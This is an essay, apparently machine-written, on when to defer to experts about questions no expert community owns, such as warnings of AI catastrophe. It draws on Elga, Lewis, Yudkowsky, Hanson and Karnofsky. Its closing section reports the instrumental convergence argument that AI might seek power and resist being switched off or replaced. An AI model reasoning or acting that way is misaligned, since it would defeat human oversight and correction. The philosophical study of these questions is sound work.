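# Judging for oneself when no expert community owns the question

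## What deference rests on, and when a question has no experts

Deference means adopting a belief because others hold it, instead of weighing the reasons oneself. Patients defer to doctors, clients to lawyers and shareholders to auditors, usually without following the reasoning behind the advice. In most such cases they rely on an expert community, a group of people who study a question for a living, criticize one another's answers and gain or lose by being right or wrong. An unowned question has no such community, though existing disciplines may cover parts of it.

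Writers on knowledge and on catastrophic risk disagree about how to answer questions that no expert community owns. Some argue that the usual reason to defer does not apply, so a careful outsider may judge alone. Others reply that neighboring disciplines still bear on the question, that experts' silence counts against the claim, that one should defer to well-informed people in general, or that nobody can answer such questions well. Much of the argument concerns warnings of catastrophe, including the warning, already being made before 2015, that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The dispute draws on recent philosophical work on disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers began to study the topic rigorously, as a group, only in this century.

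### Why deferring usually pays

Experts normally have more information than an outsider, more practice in using it, and more experience of finding out that they were wrong. The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, takes his local weather forecaster as the simplest example. If she puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, so does he. In symbols, his probability for any claim H about the weather, given that the forecaster has the probabilities P′, equals hers:

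P(H | forecaster has P′) = P′(H)

Elga points out that when he does this, he trusts both her information, since she knows everything he knows about the weather and more, and her judgment, meaning how she forms opinions from that information. Either kind of trust can be misplaced, because a forecaster may be drunk and misread excellent data, or may be sober but lack a relevant fact. If Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds and she still puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, he should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding. And if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she had lost her mind. Elga therefore thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable and that most real cases call for partial deference.

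Practice and correction make the forecaster's judgment worth trusting. In *How accurate are our public forecasts?*, the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, describes how it checks its global model against international standards and compares it with other centers' models. It reports that its four-day forecast is now as accurate as its one-day forecast was 30 years ago. That is an agency's account of its own work, but American hurricane records also show forecasts improving. In Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* (2024), Hannah Ritchie reports that predictions of a hurricane's position 72 hours ahead missed by more than 400 nautical miles in the 1960s and 70s and now miss by less than 80. She credits denser observations, faster computers and better methods, all of which an amateur with a barometer lacks.

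Weather forecasting is a favorable case, however, because forecasters learn within days whether they were right. People who study events that happen once a century, or have never happened, get far less feedback, so their years of practice are weaker evidence of good judgment.

### Epistemic modesty

Epistemic modesty is the view that one's own opinion deserves no more weight than that of anyone equally able to judge. Gregory Lewis defends a strong version of it in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). His main argument starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. They are equally good at identifying trees, and each has told the other everything that seems relevant. Adam's credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the tree is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4.

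Lewis then brings in Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree but knows both credences and that Adam and Beatrice are equals. Oliver has no reason to favor either, so he should settle on 0.6. Over ten thousand such disagreements, he would make smaller errors by averaging their credences than by favoring one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equals, so whatever makes 0.6 the best estimate for Oliver makes it the best estimate for them, and they should both adopt it.

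Adam may feel that this throws away his own evidence, since the leaf shapes still look to him like an oak's. Lewis answers that Adam already counted the leaf shapes when he said 0.8 and not something lower, so moving the average back toward 0.8 because of them would count them twice.

If people's errors are independent and scatter around the truth, the expected error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. The average of ten guesses has about a third of the expected error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. For cases where the other person is a superior rather than an equal, Lewis compares the outsider's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial.

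Lewis admits that splitting the difference is not an exact rule, and he borrows a counterexample from Hal Finney. Two coins are tossed out of sight and both land heads. One person sees only the first coin, another sees only the second, and each reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. The average is 1/2, but both people can now be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. Averaging suits people who weigh the same evidence differently, but people with different evidence can sometimes do much better by working out what the other must have seen.

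A more common complaint is that giving peers' opinions equal weight with one's own leaves a person with no convictions. Elga, who defends equal weight, describes the complaint as being that one's peers hold every possible position on any contested matter, so one would have to suspend judgment about almost everything interesting. He denies that the view has this result, and he thinks the alternative is worse. Someone who favored his own side in each dispute with an equal could come to think himself the better judge merely by counting the disputes and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes. Lewis concedes a further difficulty: most epistemologists reject views as conciliatory as his, so a consistently modest person might have to give up modesty. He has no full solution and exempts modesty from its own rule.

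Lewis's rough practical rule is to find the plausible expert class for a question and believe what it converges on, or to have little confidence in any answer if its members disagree. On the minimum wage, for instance, that class is economists. Someone following the rule has to choose the right people but doesn't have to study the question itself, and the advice is clear as long as there are suitable people to choose.

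### Absence and error

Lewis considers two ways in which relying on experts might fail an inquirer. The first is a surprising absence of expertise, where an important topic ought to have attracted specialists but has not, so a newcomer can learn about as much as anyone knows with little effort. His example is nicotine. Public health specialists know a great deal about what smoking does to people but usually much less about the effects of nicotine itself. The second is a surprising error of expertise, where specialists exist but something about how people become specialists biases their opinions away from the truth. His example is free will. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely to think that free will is incompatible with determinism, so a reader who is sure that God does not exist might discount their views and side with the other philosophers.

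Claiming that a question has no experts, which is the subject here, requires different proof from claiming that the experts are wrong. Someone who says the experts are wrong has to explain why a whole body of trained people made a mistake and why the same fault doesn't affect him. Lewis's test question for all such people is "How are you better?" To claim that there are no experts, a person only has to show that nobody has done the work. This is a smaller claim, but it is easier to make by mistake, because an outsider who hasn't searched very hard will also find no experts. Lewis suspects that in many cases some nearby specialists do know the answer.

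### When a question has an owner

Whether a question has an expert community is seldom a matter of yes or no. Four tests help to place it:

- People study the question as their job, so that somebody has the time and the data that an outsider lacks.
- They share methods and criticize one another, so that a mistake is likely to meet a colleague who can spot it.
- They gain by being right. The reward need not follow the truth exactly. Drug companies want evidence that supports their products, but as Lewis observes, a drug that works makes such evidence easier to get.
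- Their findings reach others. Ritchie notes that forecasters accurately predicted many of the deadliest weather disasters of recent decades, and that what commonly failed was communication.

A community that fails the last test may know the answer, but an outsider has nothing to defer to.

The question of tomorrow's weather meets all four conditions. Meteorologists work on it full time, test their models against one another's, are publicly embarrassed when they are badly wrong, and publish the results for anyone to see.

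Experts only partly own the question of whether it is safe to eat food that has been on the floor for less than five seconds. Food science is an established discipline with laboratories and journals, but for a long time food scientists gave this belief little attention. Ohio State University's *Chow Line* describes an early test in which a professor and his final-year biology students dropped food on different floors for between three and 30 seconds and found that time on the floor mattered. The study never appeared in a scientific journal, though a university press release quoting the professor concluded that the five-second rule "is real." Later the food scientist Donald Schaffner and a graduate student, Robyn Miranda, studied the question because the practice was so widespread. Rutgers' *Sometimes bacteria can transfer in less than a second* reports that moisture, the type of surface and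 contact time all affect how many bacteria move, and that some move in under a second. Schaffner remarked that at least two television programs had covered the rule while peer-reviewed research on it was limited. Until his study came out, anyone looking for expert opinion would have found mainly a press release. Both studies found that contact time matters, but the public had lacked a second group of specialists to check whether that finding supported the rule.

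Some questions have no expert community at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one sibling remembers the family piano in the living room and the other remembers it in the den. Nobody studies this for a living, there is no shared method for settling it, nobody earns anything by getting it right, and no publication will report the answer. A question of more general interest can be nearly as neglected. Lewis once tried to estimate how much more healthy life people have because of one doctor's career than they would have had without that doctor, and he thought he might be the world's leading expert on the question because no one else had really looked.

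The piano example also shows that a person can have good reason to listen to others where no experts exist. The sister lived in the house too and has an equally good memory, so her disagreement is evidence that the piano was in the den. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes experts, who must pass an absolute threshold of knowledge, from epistemic authorities, who need only be much better placed than the person consulting them. An older cousin who had tuned the piano every summer would be an authority on where it stood without being an expert. Even when there is no expert community to defer to, some people may know more about a question than others.

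### Investigating, acting and believing

People who cite the lack of experts on a question may be trying to justify investigating a claim, acting on it, or believing it with confidence. Each of these needs a different amount of support.

People can investigate a claim without first deciding whether it is true. Schaffner and Miranda could test the five-second rule as long as the question seemed worth an experiment. Lewis allows this even for people who disagree with a settled consensus. He distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights," which reflects their own reading of the evidence, from their credence "all things considered," which also takes in what others think. Someone may develop an unpopular theory based on the first credence while admitting, based on the second, that it is probably wrong. Keeping the two separate also helps other people combine opinions correctly. If Beatrice moves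 from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam and then reports 0.6 as her own reading, a third person who averages the reports will count part of Adam's opinion twice.

Action depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor whose colleagues cannot say whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but waiting is still a choice, because the patient goes without surgery in the meantime. A low probability of harm can also justify acting. If a slice of dropped toast is worth 20 cents to its owner and food poisoning would cost him $200, he should throw the toast away once the chance of illness exceeds one in a thousand. At those odds, he would still be right to believe the toast was harmless.

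These differences rarely cause trouble where a trusted expert community exists. *Deference done better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions instead of one's own, so a person who defers takes beliefs and decisions from the same source. Without experts, people can mistake a good reason to investigate a claim for a good reason to believe it.

Confident belief in a claim needs evidence that favors the claim over its denial. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Lewis mentions a man who thinks that the garbage collectors come on Thursday and then sees all his neighbors' bins out on Tuesday. Suppose he began with a 20 percent credence in Tuesday, or odds of 1 to 4, and that the chance of seeing all the bins out is 90 percent if collection is on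 Tuesday and 3 percent if it is on Thursday, since the whole street would have to be mistaken. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 30 to 4, which raises his credence in Tuesday to about 88 percent. A ratio of 1 would have left his credence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would have lowered it.

*Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of rules for using expert advice, treats an expert's report as data. A highly competent expert's report is much more probable if it is true than if it is false, so it is strong evidence. An incompetent expert's report is about equally probable either way, so it is very weak evidence. The number of people who agree matters less if they copied one another. For example, if every household on a street put its bins out because the corner house did, a man who saw the bins would learn only what that one household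 remembered about collection day.

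## The argument that deference fails where nobody is rewarded for the right answer

An incompetent expert's report is weak evidence. Some writers argue that a competent expert's report is weak evidence too if the expert has nothing to gain by being right. Their argument has three premises:

1. Expert opinion is evidence because something selects for true answers, as quick feedback does in weather forecasting.
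2. On some questions nothing selects for true answers. Nobody earns money, promotion or respect by getting them right, and nobody loses anything by getting them wrong.
3. On those questions experts would say much the same thing, or stay equally silent, whatever the truth was. Their opinion and their silence both have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The conclusion is that an outsider's own reasoning should count for relatively more on these questions than it does elsewhere.

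The argument is plausible only if "reward" includes more than money. Few mathematicians get rich from a proof, but their colleagues can check every step, and a failed proof hurts its author's reputation. Some people also care about the truth for its own sake. The argument therefore applies only where pay, criticism, feedback and curiosity are all weak, or where they push people toward something other than the truth.

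Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Inadequate Equilibria*. Yudkowsky works on artificial intelligence and decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, describes the book as partly an inquiry into whether individual reason has any role when people can simply trust expert consensus. Early in the book, Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 researchers put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, the study of designs and goals that stay safe as AI becomes more capable. He asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful alignment work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it.

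### Efficient, inexploitable and inadequate systems

Yudkowsky starts with the share prices of large companies, which he thinks modern civilization estimates better than anything else. Investment firms hire people with physics doctorates, give them enormous computers and pay them more when they beat the market. Traders soon learn whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it, and those trades correct the price.

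Economists call such a price efficient. For Yudkowsky this means that a given person can't predict its average change. Suppose an investor thinks that a share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15 and a 50 percent chance of staying put. The expected change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = 0, so the investor thinks the price may well move but has no reason to buy or sell. Yudkowsky defers completely to such prices and treats any contrary hunch as his own mistake.

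Other prices are wrong in ways that nobody can exploit. In an invented town called Boomville, 20,000 overoptimistic buyers compete for 10,000 houses. Ten thousand fund managers correctly expect prices to fall, but they can't sell the houses short, which would mean borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later for less. Prices therefore stay too high. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable because an outsider can know that a house costs too much but can't profit from knowing it. So a person's failure to get rich from an unusual belief doesn't show that the belief is false.

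Most of the book concerns a broader property, adequacy. A system is adequate at some task if the people in it take the good opportunities within their reach, such as any chance to save 10,000 lives for $100,000, and inadequate if they don't. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simplified academic field. Some researcher will take up any project that yields at least two citations per day of work, and some grantmaker will fund any project that produces a year of healthy life for $100. A project that would produce a thousand healthy years per dollar but few citations does not get done.

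If grantmakers were willing to fund the project, a single researcher who cared more about health than about citations could fix this by taking it on. But if grantmakers care about prestige and the project has none, that researcher can't get a grant, and a new grantmaker who cared more about health would struggle to find a qualified researcher. The project will then go undone even if everyone in the field is clever and hardworking. An outsider who proposes it shouldn't expect great success either, because journals and grantmakers have no more reason to reward an outsider than anyone else.

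### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups: decision-makers who don't benefit from good decisions, information that some people have and others lack, and bad Nash equilibria.

Yudkowsky's main example of the wrong people deciding is Japan's central bank, which he believed was damaging the economy by creating too little money. A friend asked how he could claim to know this about a subject outside his own field. He answered that the bank's governors received no bonus when the economy grew and that nobody else had the power to correct them. Investors who noticed the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it. He therefore thought it would be "not much of a surprise" if the governors were incompetent. Less than a month after the exchange, the bank changed course under a new governor and began creating huge amounts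 of money. The economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3 percent.

Yudkowsky admits that he cherry-picked this example, and it is weaker than it looks. One spell of growth in one country has many possible causes. When the book's first chapter appeared online, a commenter pointed out that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1992 to 2007, not far below the American rate of 2.0 percent. The commenter added that central banks have reason to be cautious, because mistakes in monetary policy have done great harm in the past. There were also experts on the question. Yudkowsky followed economists such as Scott Sumner, whose earlier predictions had impressed him, and Nobel laureates had criticized the bank too. At most, the example shows an outsider picking the right side in a dispute among experts.

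Unequal information causes failure when the person who knows something can't convince the person who makes the decision. A donor who can't tell sound research on a strange question from confident nonsense has no way to reward the sound research, even if she wants to.

Yudkowsky puts the most weight on bad Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior, even if another arrangement would be better for everyone. A neglected question can get stuck in one. Young researchers avoid it because no journal publishes work on it, and as long as they avoid it, no journal will.

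These causes can explain why experts are silent as well as why they are wrong. Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. A standard lightbox had not helped her but a stay in Chile had, so he wondered whether much more artificial light would work. He found no study of the idea online, but he did not conclude that it was bad, because he doubted that medical researchers would have tested it or that he would have found the result if they had. He put up 130 bright bulbs, and his wife's symptoms mostly went away.

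This trial had one patient and no comparison group. A reader later told Yudkowsky that somebody had already tried the idea and described it online. He had been right that his search might miss an existing answer, but anyone who claims that a question has no experts may have missed them in the same way.

### Seeing inadequacy everywhere

Someone who looks for bad incentives will always find some, so finding one proves little. Yudkowsky warns that careless people will detect inadequacy whether or not it is there, and he compares seeing the same thing everywhere to being blind. He recommends checking each cynical explanation against what people actually do. For example, when American babies were dying of liver damage and a better nutrition product was hard to buy, some parents drove for hours every month to get it from a hospital in Boston. Indifferent parents would not have done that, which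 counts against the cynical explanation that the babies' parents didn't much care.

Yudkowsky also describes a case in which his suspicion of experts misled him. After reading attacks on string theory, he doubted that physicists could predict a new kind of particle, and he bet $25 at even odds that they would not find the Higgs boson. By then, experiments had ruled out 90 percent of the particle's possible mass range. Someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 in the physicists' favor should have cut them tenfold, to 9 to 10, or about 47 percent. The bet therefore made sense only for someone whose initial confidence in the physicists was no higher than about 90 percent. They found the particle in the remaining tenth of the range, and Yudkowsky decided he should have trusted them more.

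He thinks a person might substantially improve what civilization knows up to twice in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, a few weeks of research might produce a better solution to some personal problem than the standard one. He thinks a person can pick the right side in an existing dispute among experts much more often.

In *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson accepts the claim about personal problems. Officials who put up road signs, for example, often want to please residents who dislike through traffic, so a driver with a map can find a better route than the signs suggest. But he finds little support for the claim about picking sides. Reasonable people could all agree that an institution is broken, and agree on when to bypass it, without any of them becoming better able to judge which of two quarreling experts is right.

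### How much more one's own judgment counts

Suppose a person thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then consults an expert who is rewarded for being right and answers such questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If the expert endorses the claim, the person's confidence in it rises to 90 percent. An expert with nothing to gain from being right might be right only 55 percent of the time, and that expert's endorsement would raise the person's confidence to 55 percent. If the person has no expert to ask and his own judgment is right 60 percent of the time, judging the claim true raises his confidence to 60 percent.

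When the person and the expert disagree, and their errors are independent, he can multiply the likelihood ratios:

| Evidence | Odds for the claim | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded expert in favor | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Unrewarded expert in favor | 11 to 9 | 55% |
| Own judgment in favor | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Own judgment in favor, rewarded expert against | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Own judgment in favor, unrewarded expert against | 27 to 22 | 55% |

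When a person disagrees with a rewarded expert, his own judgment raises his belief in his answer only from 10 percent to 14 percent, so he should still side with the expert. If the expert is unrewarded, it raises that belief from 45 percent to 55 percent, which is enough for him to favor his own answer. His judgment now counts for more relative to the expert's, but it is still right only 60 percent of the time. He is also worse off overall, since he could have been right 90 percent of the time by following a good expert.

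Several unrewarded experts can still outweigh him. If three independently reject the claim, his belief in it falls to 45 percent, even though he favors it himself. Agreement among eleven such experts is slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of one rewarded expert, though much weaker if they copied one another or shared the same training. To set aside the opinion of a whole profession, an outsider has to show that its members share the same errors, not only that each has weak incentives.

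Good experts also protect people from the effects of overrating themselves. Suppose the person in the example believes he is right 80 percent of the time but is right only 60 percent of the time. When the rewarded expert disagrees with him, he will give the claim a 31 percent chance of being true instead of 14, and he will still be on the right side more often than not. When the unrewarded expert disagrees with him, he will put it at 77 percent instead of 55, so his confidence now depends on his mistake about himself.

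The argument depends heavily on where the figure of 60 percent comes from, and its defenders say less about this than about the failings of institutions. Bayesian Investor's review, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), holds that people who claim to see what others have missed need decent evidence that they are above average in the relevant skills. Yudkowsky points out that he has studied probability and common errors in reasoning. He also notes that in many experiments on bias, about 10 percent of undergraduates don't show the bias being tested, and he thinks that with practice he can match those students. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky gives no evidence that such training makes people better at judging disagreements, or better by enough to justify disagreeing as much as he does. To choose between quarreling experts, a person also needs to reason better than those experts, not just better than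 the public.

### Karnofsky's case against waiting

A milder version of the argument can be made without claiming that experts are wrong. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) argued that this could be the most important century in human history because of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Those figures are now of historical interest, but they show that he was asking people to act on a serious probability rather than a certainty.

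Karnofsky held that his claims did not contradict any expert consensus, and that AI researchers who were surveyed had given roughly similar probabilities. But he found no field of experts that studied the question. It drew on parts of AI, neuroscience, economics and other disciplines, and no job or credential made anyone an expert on the whole. He thought AI researchers seemed not to have considered it very hard, and he compared relying on them alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The companies would know some of what mattered, but forecasting a technology's effects takes different skills from building it.

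Karnofsky had some sympathy with readers who found all this too wild. Such a reader might say that the people discussing the subject were few, alike and insular, and might prefer to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had criticized one another's work and reached a consensus. Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was too small and insular, but he gave three reasons for not waiting.

The first is that there may not be time to wait for experts. He asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not yet exist. Waiting decades for the science to develop before cutting emissions would be a very bad idea. Lack of time is a good reason to act before experts agree, but only if there is already some other reason to take the danger seriously, because anyone who announces an imminent disaster can say that there is no time to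 wait.

Karnofsky's second reason is that taking the idea seriously is the best way to find out what is wrong with it. He cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state the argument precisely enough for anyone to refute it. They then produced detailed reports and paid outside experts to review them. The hypothesis survived, and he came to believe it more strongly.

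The more likely the reviewers were to find a fatal flaw if there was one, the more credibility the hypothesis should have gained from surviving their review. Suppose a sound hypothesis would always have passed. If the reviewers would have found a fatal flaw 80 percent of the time, passing has a likelihood ratio of 5. If they would have found it 20 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.25. Karnofsky acknowledged that the people with the best objections might think the whole subject too silly to discuss, and he concluded that the hypothesis needed more publicity to attract better critics.

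His third reason is that people who ignore every hypothesis without expert consensus behind it can never be among the first to notice an important problem. If everyone did this, it is hard to see how any new idea could become accepted. Karnofsky had met a similar problem at GiveWell, which looks for highly effective charities. GiveWell required strong evidence, such as randomized trials, for its top charities, and people told him that applying this standard everywhere would rule out some of the best opportunities. He was willing to run some risk of deluding himself "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most."

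He did not estimate the downside of that exchange. A person who acts on unusual warnings will catch some true ones early but also act on some false ones. Whether the habit is worthwhile depends on how many false warnings there are for each true one, and on how burdensome it is to act on them.

### Which license the argument gives

The argument strongly supports investigating a claim. If nobody has had a reason to look into a question, the lack of an answer is a poor reason to think the question is hopeless, and a newcomer is less likely to repeat somebody else's work. Karnofsky said the lack of consensus was a reason to "dig hard" before accepting his hypothesis.

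The argument gives some support for acting, but only together with an estimate of the stakes. Yudkowsky expected to spend about $600 testing his lights. If relief from winter depression was worth $6,000 to the couple, the test was worth making at any chance of success above 10 percent. Under the argument, he shouldn't put that chance close to zero merely because doctors weren't recommending the idea. He thought the chance was well above zero for medical reasons, chiefly that sunlight had already worked.

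This argument does not support confident belief. If expert opinion has a likelihood ratio close to 1, ignoring it leaves a person's belief where the other evidence put it, whether experts accept or reject the claim. In Yudkowsky's Japan example, the bank's incentives led him to think that its governors could easily be either right or wrong. His confidence that they were wrong came from reading economists and following their reasoning.

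### The amateur's own incentives

People outside an expert community have incentives too. Someone who warns of a catastrophe may enjoy having seen what others missed, may be paid by donors who share the fear, and may have friends who would think less of him if he changed his mind. None of these rewards depends on whether the warning is true. If expert opinion is weak evidence when nobody is rewarded for being right, then so is amateur opinion on the same questions.

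Yudkowsky replies that organizations have different incentives and that people can compare these without deciding who is cleverer. His example is his own employer, MIRI. When Europeans who worked on catastrophic risk asked why he and his colleagues thought they could do better than academia, he answered that MIRI was small and funded by individual donations. Its staff could spend years on a difficult problem without competing for space in the best journals, a pressure academics themselves complain about. He felt his listeners heard this as a claim to be smarter or more important than academics, when he had meant only that MIRI's arrangements looked better suited to one kind of research.

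The distinction is fair, but freedom from the pressure to publish is different from a reward for being right. It lets a researcher pursue a mistake for years as easily as the truth. Individual donors will often know less about technical research than the specialists who review academic grants, so they may be slower to notice the difference. Hanson also doubts that MIRI would keep much of the advantage individuals can have over experts. Individuals can beat experts when they act directly and the experts have to work through institutions, as when a driver ignores a road sign, but MIRI has to work through institutions too.

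Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky is really relying on a belief that he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do, and will sacrifice status and careers for it. Hanson grants that some people do care more, but people on many sides of many disputes say the same about themselves, and most of them must be wrong.

Defenders can arrange to find out when they are wrong, which is better than vouching for their own sincerity. Yudkowsky gained from his light bulbs only if his wife recovered, and he knew within a winter or two whether she had. His incentives here were probably better than those of a researcher whose career depended on publications. He also advises people to bet real money on their beliefs, as he did on the Higgs boson. Karnofsky's published reports serve a similar purpose by giving critics specific claims to challenge.

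These checks work less well for warnings of catastrophe. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will become extinct, and by the time such a warning proves right, it is too late to learn from it. People can bet on intermediate steps, and Yudkowsky lost money to a friend who had predicted faster progress than he had on certain measures of AI performance. But such bets test beliefs about the speed of AI progress, and he could win all of them and still be wrong about where that progress leads.

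## The reply that established disciplines already answer parts of the question

A warning of catastrophe depends on many smaller claims, some of which have their own expert communities. Economists study how fast economies can grow, and security researchers study how intruders get past defenses, even if they have never thought about AI catastrophe. An adjacent field is an established discipline whose experts can answer part of an unowned question. One reply to the argument from missing rewards is that an outsider should still defer to these experts on the parts they know. An economist may gain nothing by being right about AI catastrophe, but she does gain by being right about growth, so her opinion about growth is still good evidence.

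### Nearby, distant and imagined experts

Lewis thinks there are usually some experts even where a specialty seems to be missing. In his nicotine example, health researchers in various other specialties know about the drug. A newcomer might need a lot of work just to catch up with them, so he shouldn't assume after a few weeks of reading that he knows more than they do.

Where nobody has studied a question, Lewis compares his answer with what experts in more distant fields believe. For example, his estimate of the good done by one doctor's career was low, and he was reassured that experts broadly agree medical practice played only a minor role in making people healthier. A check like this catches only large errors, because many figures for a single doctor would fit the same finding.

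Lewis also asks himself whether many people at least as reasonable as he is would agree with him if they looked into the question. For the doctor estimate he had used statistical methods that a specialist could probably apply better, and reasonable people often distrust such methods elsewhere, so he became less confident in his result. These imagined experts know only what Lewis knows, so they add no evidence. They can remind him of doubts he would raise about anyone else's work, but someone sure of himself can just as easily imagine them agreeing. Lewis mentions a stricter test, which he credits to Pablo Stafforini. An outsider and a skeptic hire a real expert to read the outsider's argument. The skeptic pays her fee if she changes her mind; otherwise the outsider pays.

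This requires finding the right field, which can be hard. Lewis gives the example of space travel, where astronomers might have seemed the natural experts on whether it was possible. Astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed on how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but astronomers had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build an engine to produce it. Someone who deferred to them on the whole question would have gone wrong. Lewis therefore considers a compromise in which a person works out for himself how the parts of a question fit together and takes the experts' word on each part.

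He also sees that people could abuse the compromise, because whoever divides up a question also chooses which experts to consult. For example, a Christian could accept the scientific view that a dead man is very unlikely to come back to life naturally, but say that the real issue is whether Jesus rose supernaturally. The Christian would then consult philosophers of religion, many of whom already believe.

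### Specialists outside their own fields

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), describes another difficulty with consulting the nearest specialist. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who judges questions in another without the evidence or skills to judge them well. A well-known example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment.

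Some questions make trespassing hard to avoid because answering them takes evidence and methods from several fields. The question of AI catastrophe, for example, involves predicting how often AI systems will have accidents, which belongs to machine learning, and how governments will react to them, which belongs to political science. A researcher from either field is partly an outsider to the question as a whole and trespasses when making the other field's prediction.

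Ballantyne's point weakens the claim of any one profession, including AI researchers, to be the authority on the whole question. It doesn't strengthen the amateur's claim, though, because he trespasses on every field at once. He does best to learn where each specialist's knowledge stops and defer to her up to that point.

### Which disciplines bear on AI catastrophe

The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has four main parts, and each has adjacent fields:

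| Part of the question | Adjacent fields | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| When could AI become powerful enough to be dangerous? | Computer science, neuroscience, growth economics | The cost of training AI, the brain's computing power, limits on growth |
| Would its goals lead it to seek power? | Decision theory, machine learning | Which means serve many different ends, how trained systems behave |
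| Could people keep control of it? | Computer security, organizational studies | How attackers get past defenses, why safeguards fail |
| Would governments and companies respond in time? | Political science, history | Treaties, bans on technologies, reactions to accidents |

Karnofsky listed the questions behind Open Philanthropy's reports on transformative AI and the fields each question draws on. Comparing AI models with brains takes neuroscience as well as AI, and comparing the models' abilities with those of animals takes ethology, the study of animal behavior. Predicting the cost of training a large system takes AI and curve-fitting. Judging whether people overhyped AI in the past takes history. His list also includes philosophy, probability and growth economics. But all of his questions are about how AI is progressing, when it might become transformative, or how fast the economy might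 then grow. They belong to the first part of the argument, and none concerns dangerous goals, control or the response of governments.

Outside specialists reviewed four of the reports. Machine-learning researchers reviewed an estimate of when someone could afford to train a model as big as a human brain for the hardest tasks humans do. Neuroscientists reviewed a report on the brain's computing power, which drew on more than 20 conversations with experts. Economists reviewed a report on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed a forecast made from very little information. Two others, on the long-run path of economic growth and on past predictions about AI, had no outside review, though much of the analysis in the first reappeared in the explosive growth report.

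According to Karnofsky, some reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points, but no disagreement seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus. His organization had commissioned the work, so his summary is not independent. Avoiding such a contradiction is also easy on subjects with little consensus.

The report that the economists reviewed defines explosive growth as growth in the world economy of more than 30 percent a year. At that rate the economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. The report concluded that economics offers no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century, and that on one plausible economic view sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth. This answers people who think economists have already ruled the idea out, but it provides much less support for thinking that explosive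 growth will happen.

The reviewed reports also gave very different probabilities. In Karnofsky's summary, the report based on brain size put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent. The report that considered only how long people had been trying to build such AI, how much they had invested and their lack of success so far put it at 20 percent. The lower figure deliberately leaves out most of what people know about AI, so the two don't directly conflict. Still, somebody had to decide how far that knowledge should move the estimate from 20 percent toward 80. Karnofsky settled on a probability of about two-thirds, and no discipline had a method for checking whether he had chosen well.

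Some recent philosophical work applies adjacent fields more critically. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is far more intelligent than people. He argues that this assumes implausible rates of growth. In many areas of research, for example, good ideas have become harder to find, so each advance takes more effort than the last. If AI research follows the same pattern, self-improvement could slow down. In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025) reply in part that AI with roughly human intelligence could already threaten humanity, in which case Thorstad could be right about self-improvement without having shown that AI is safe.

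Decision theorists have examined whether AI would seek power. The usual argument that it would, called instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so systems with very different goals might all seek power. J. Dmitri Gallow tested this argument using formal decision theory. In a reply to critics of their paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say Gallow's work shows that some traditional versions of the argument may fail, at least for someone who knows nothing about the AI's goals. They think the argument becomes stronger once it includes facts about the AI's situation. For example, AI systems will have more reason to resist if people constantly destroy them, replace them and take what they produce.

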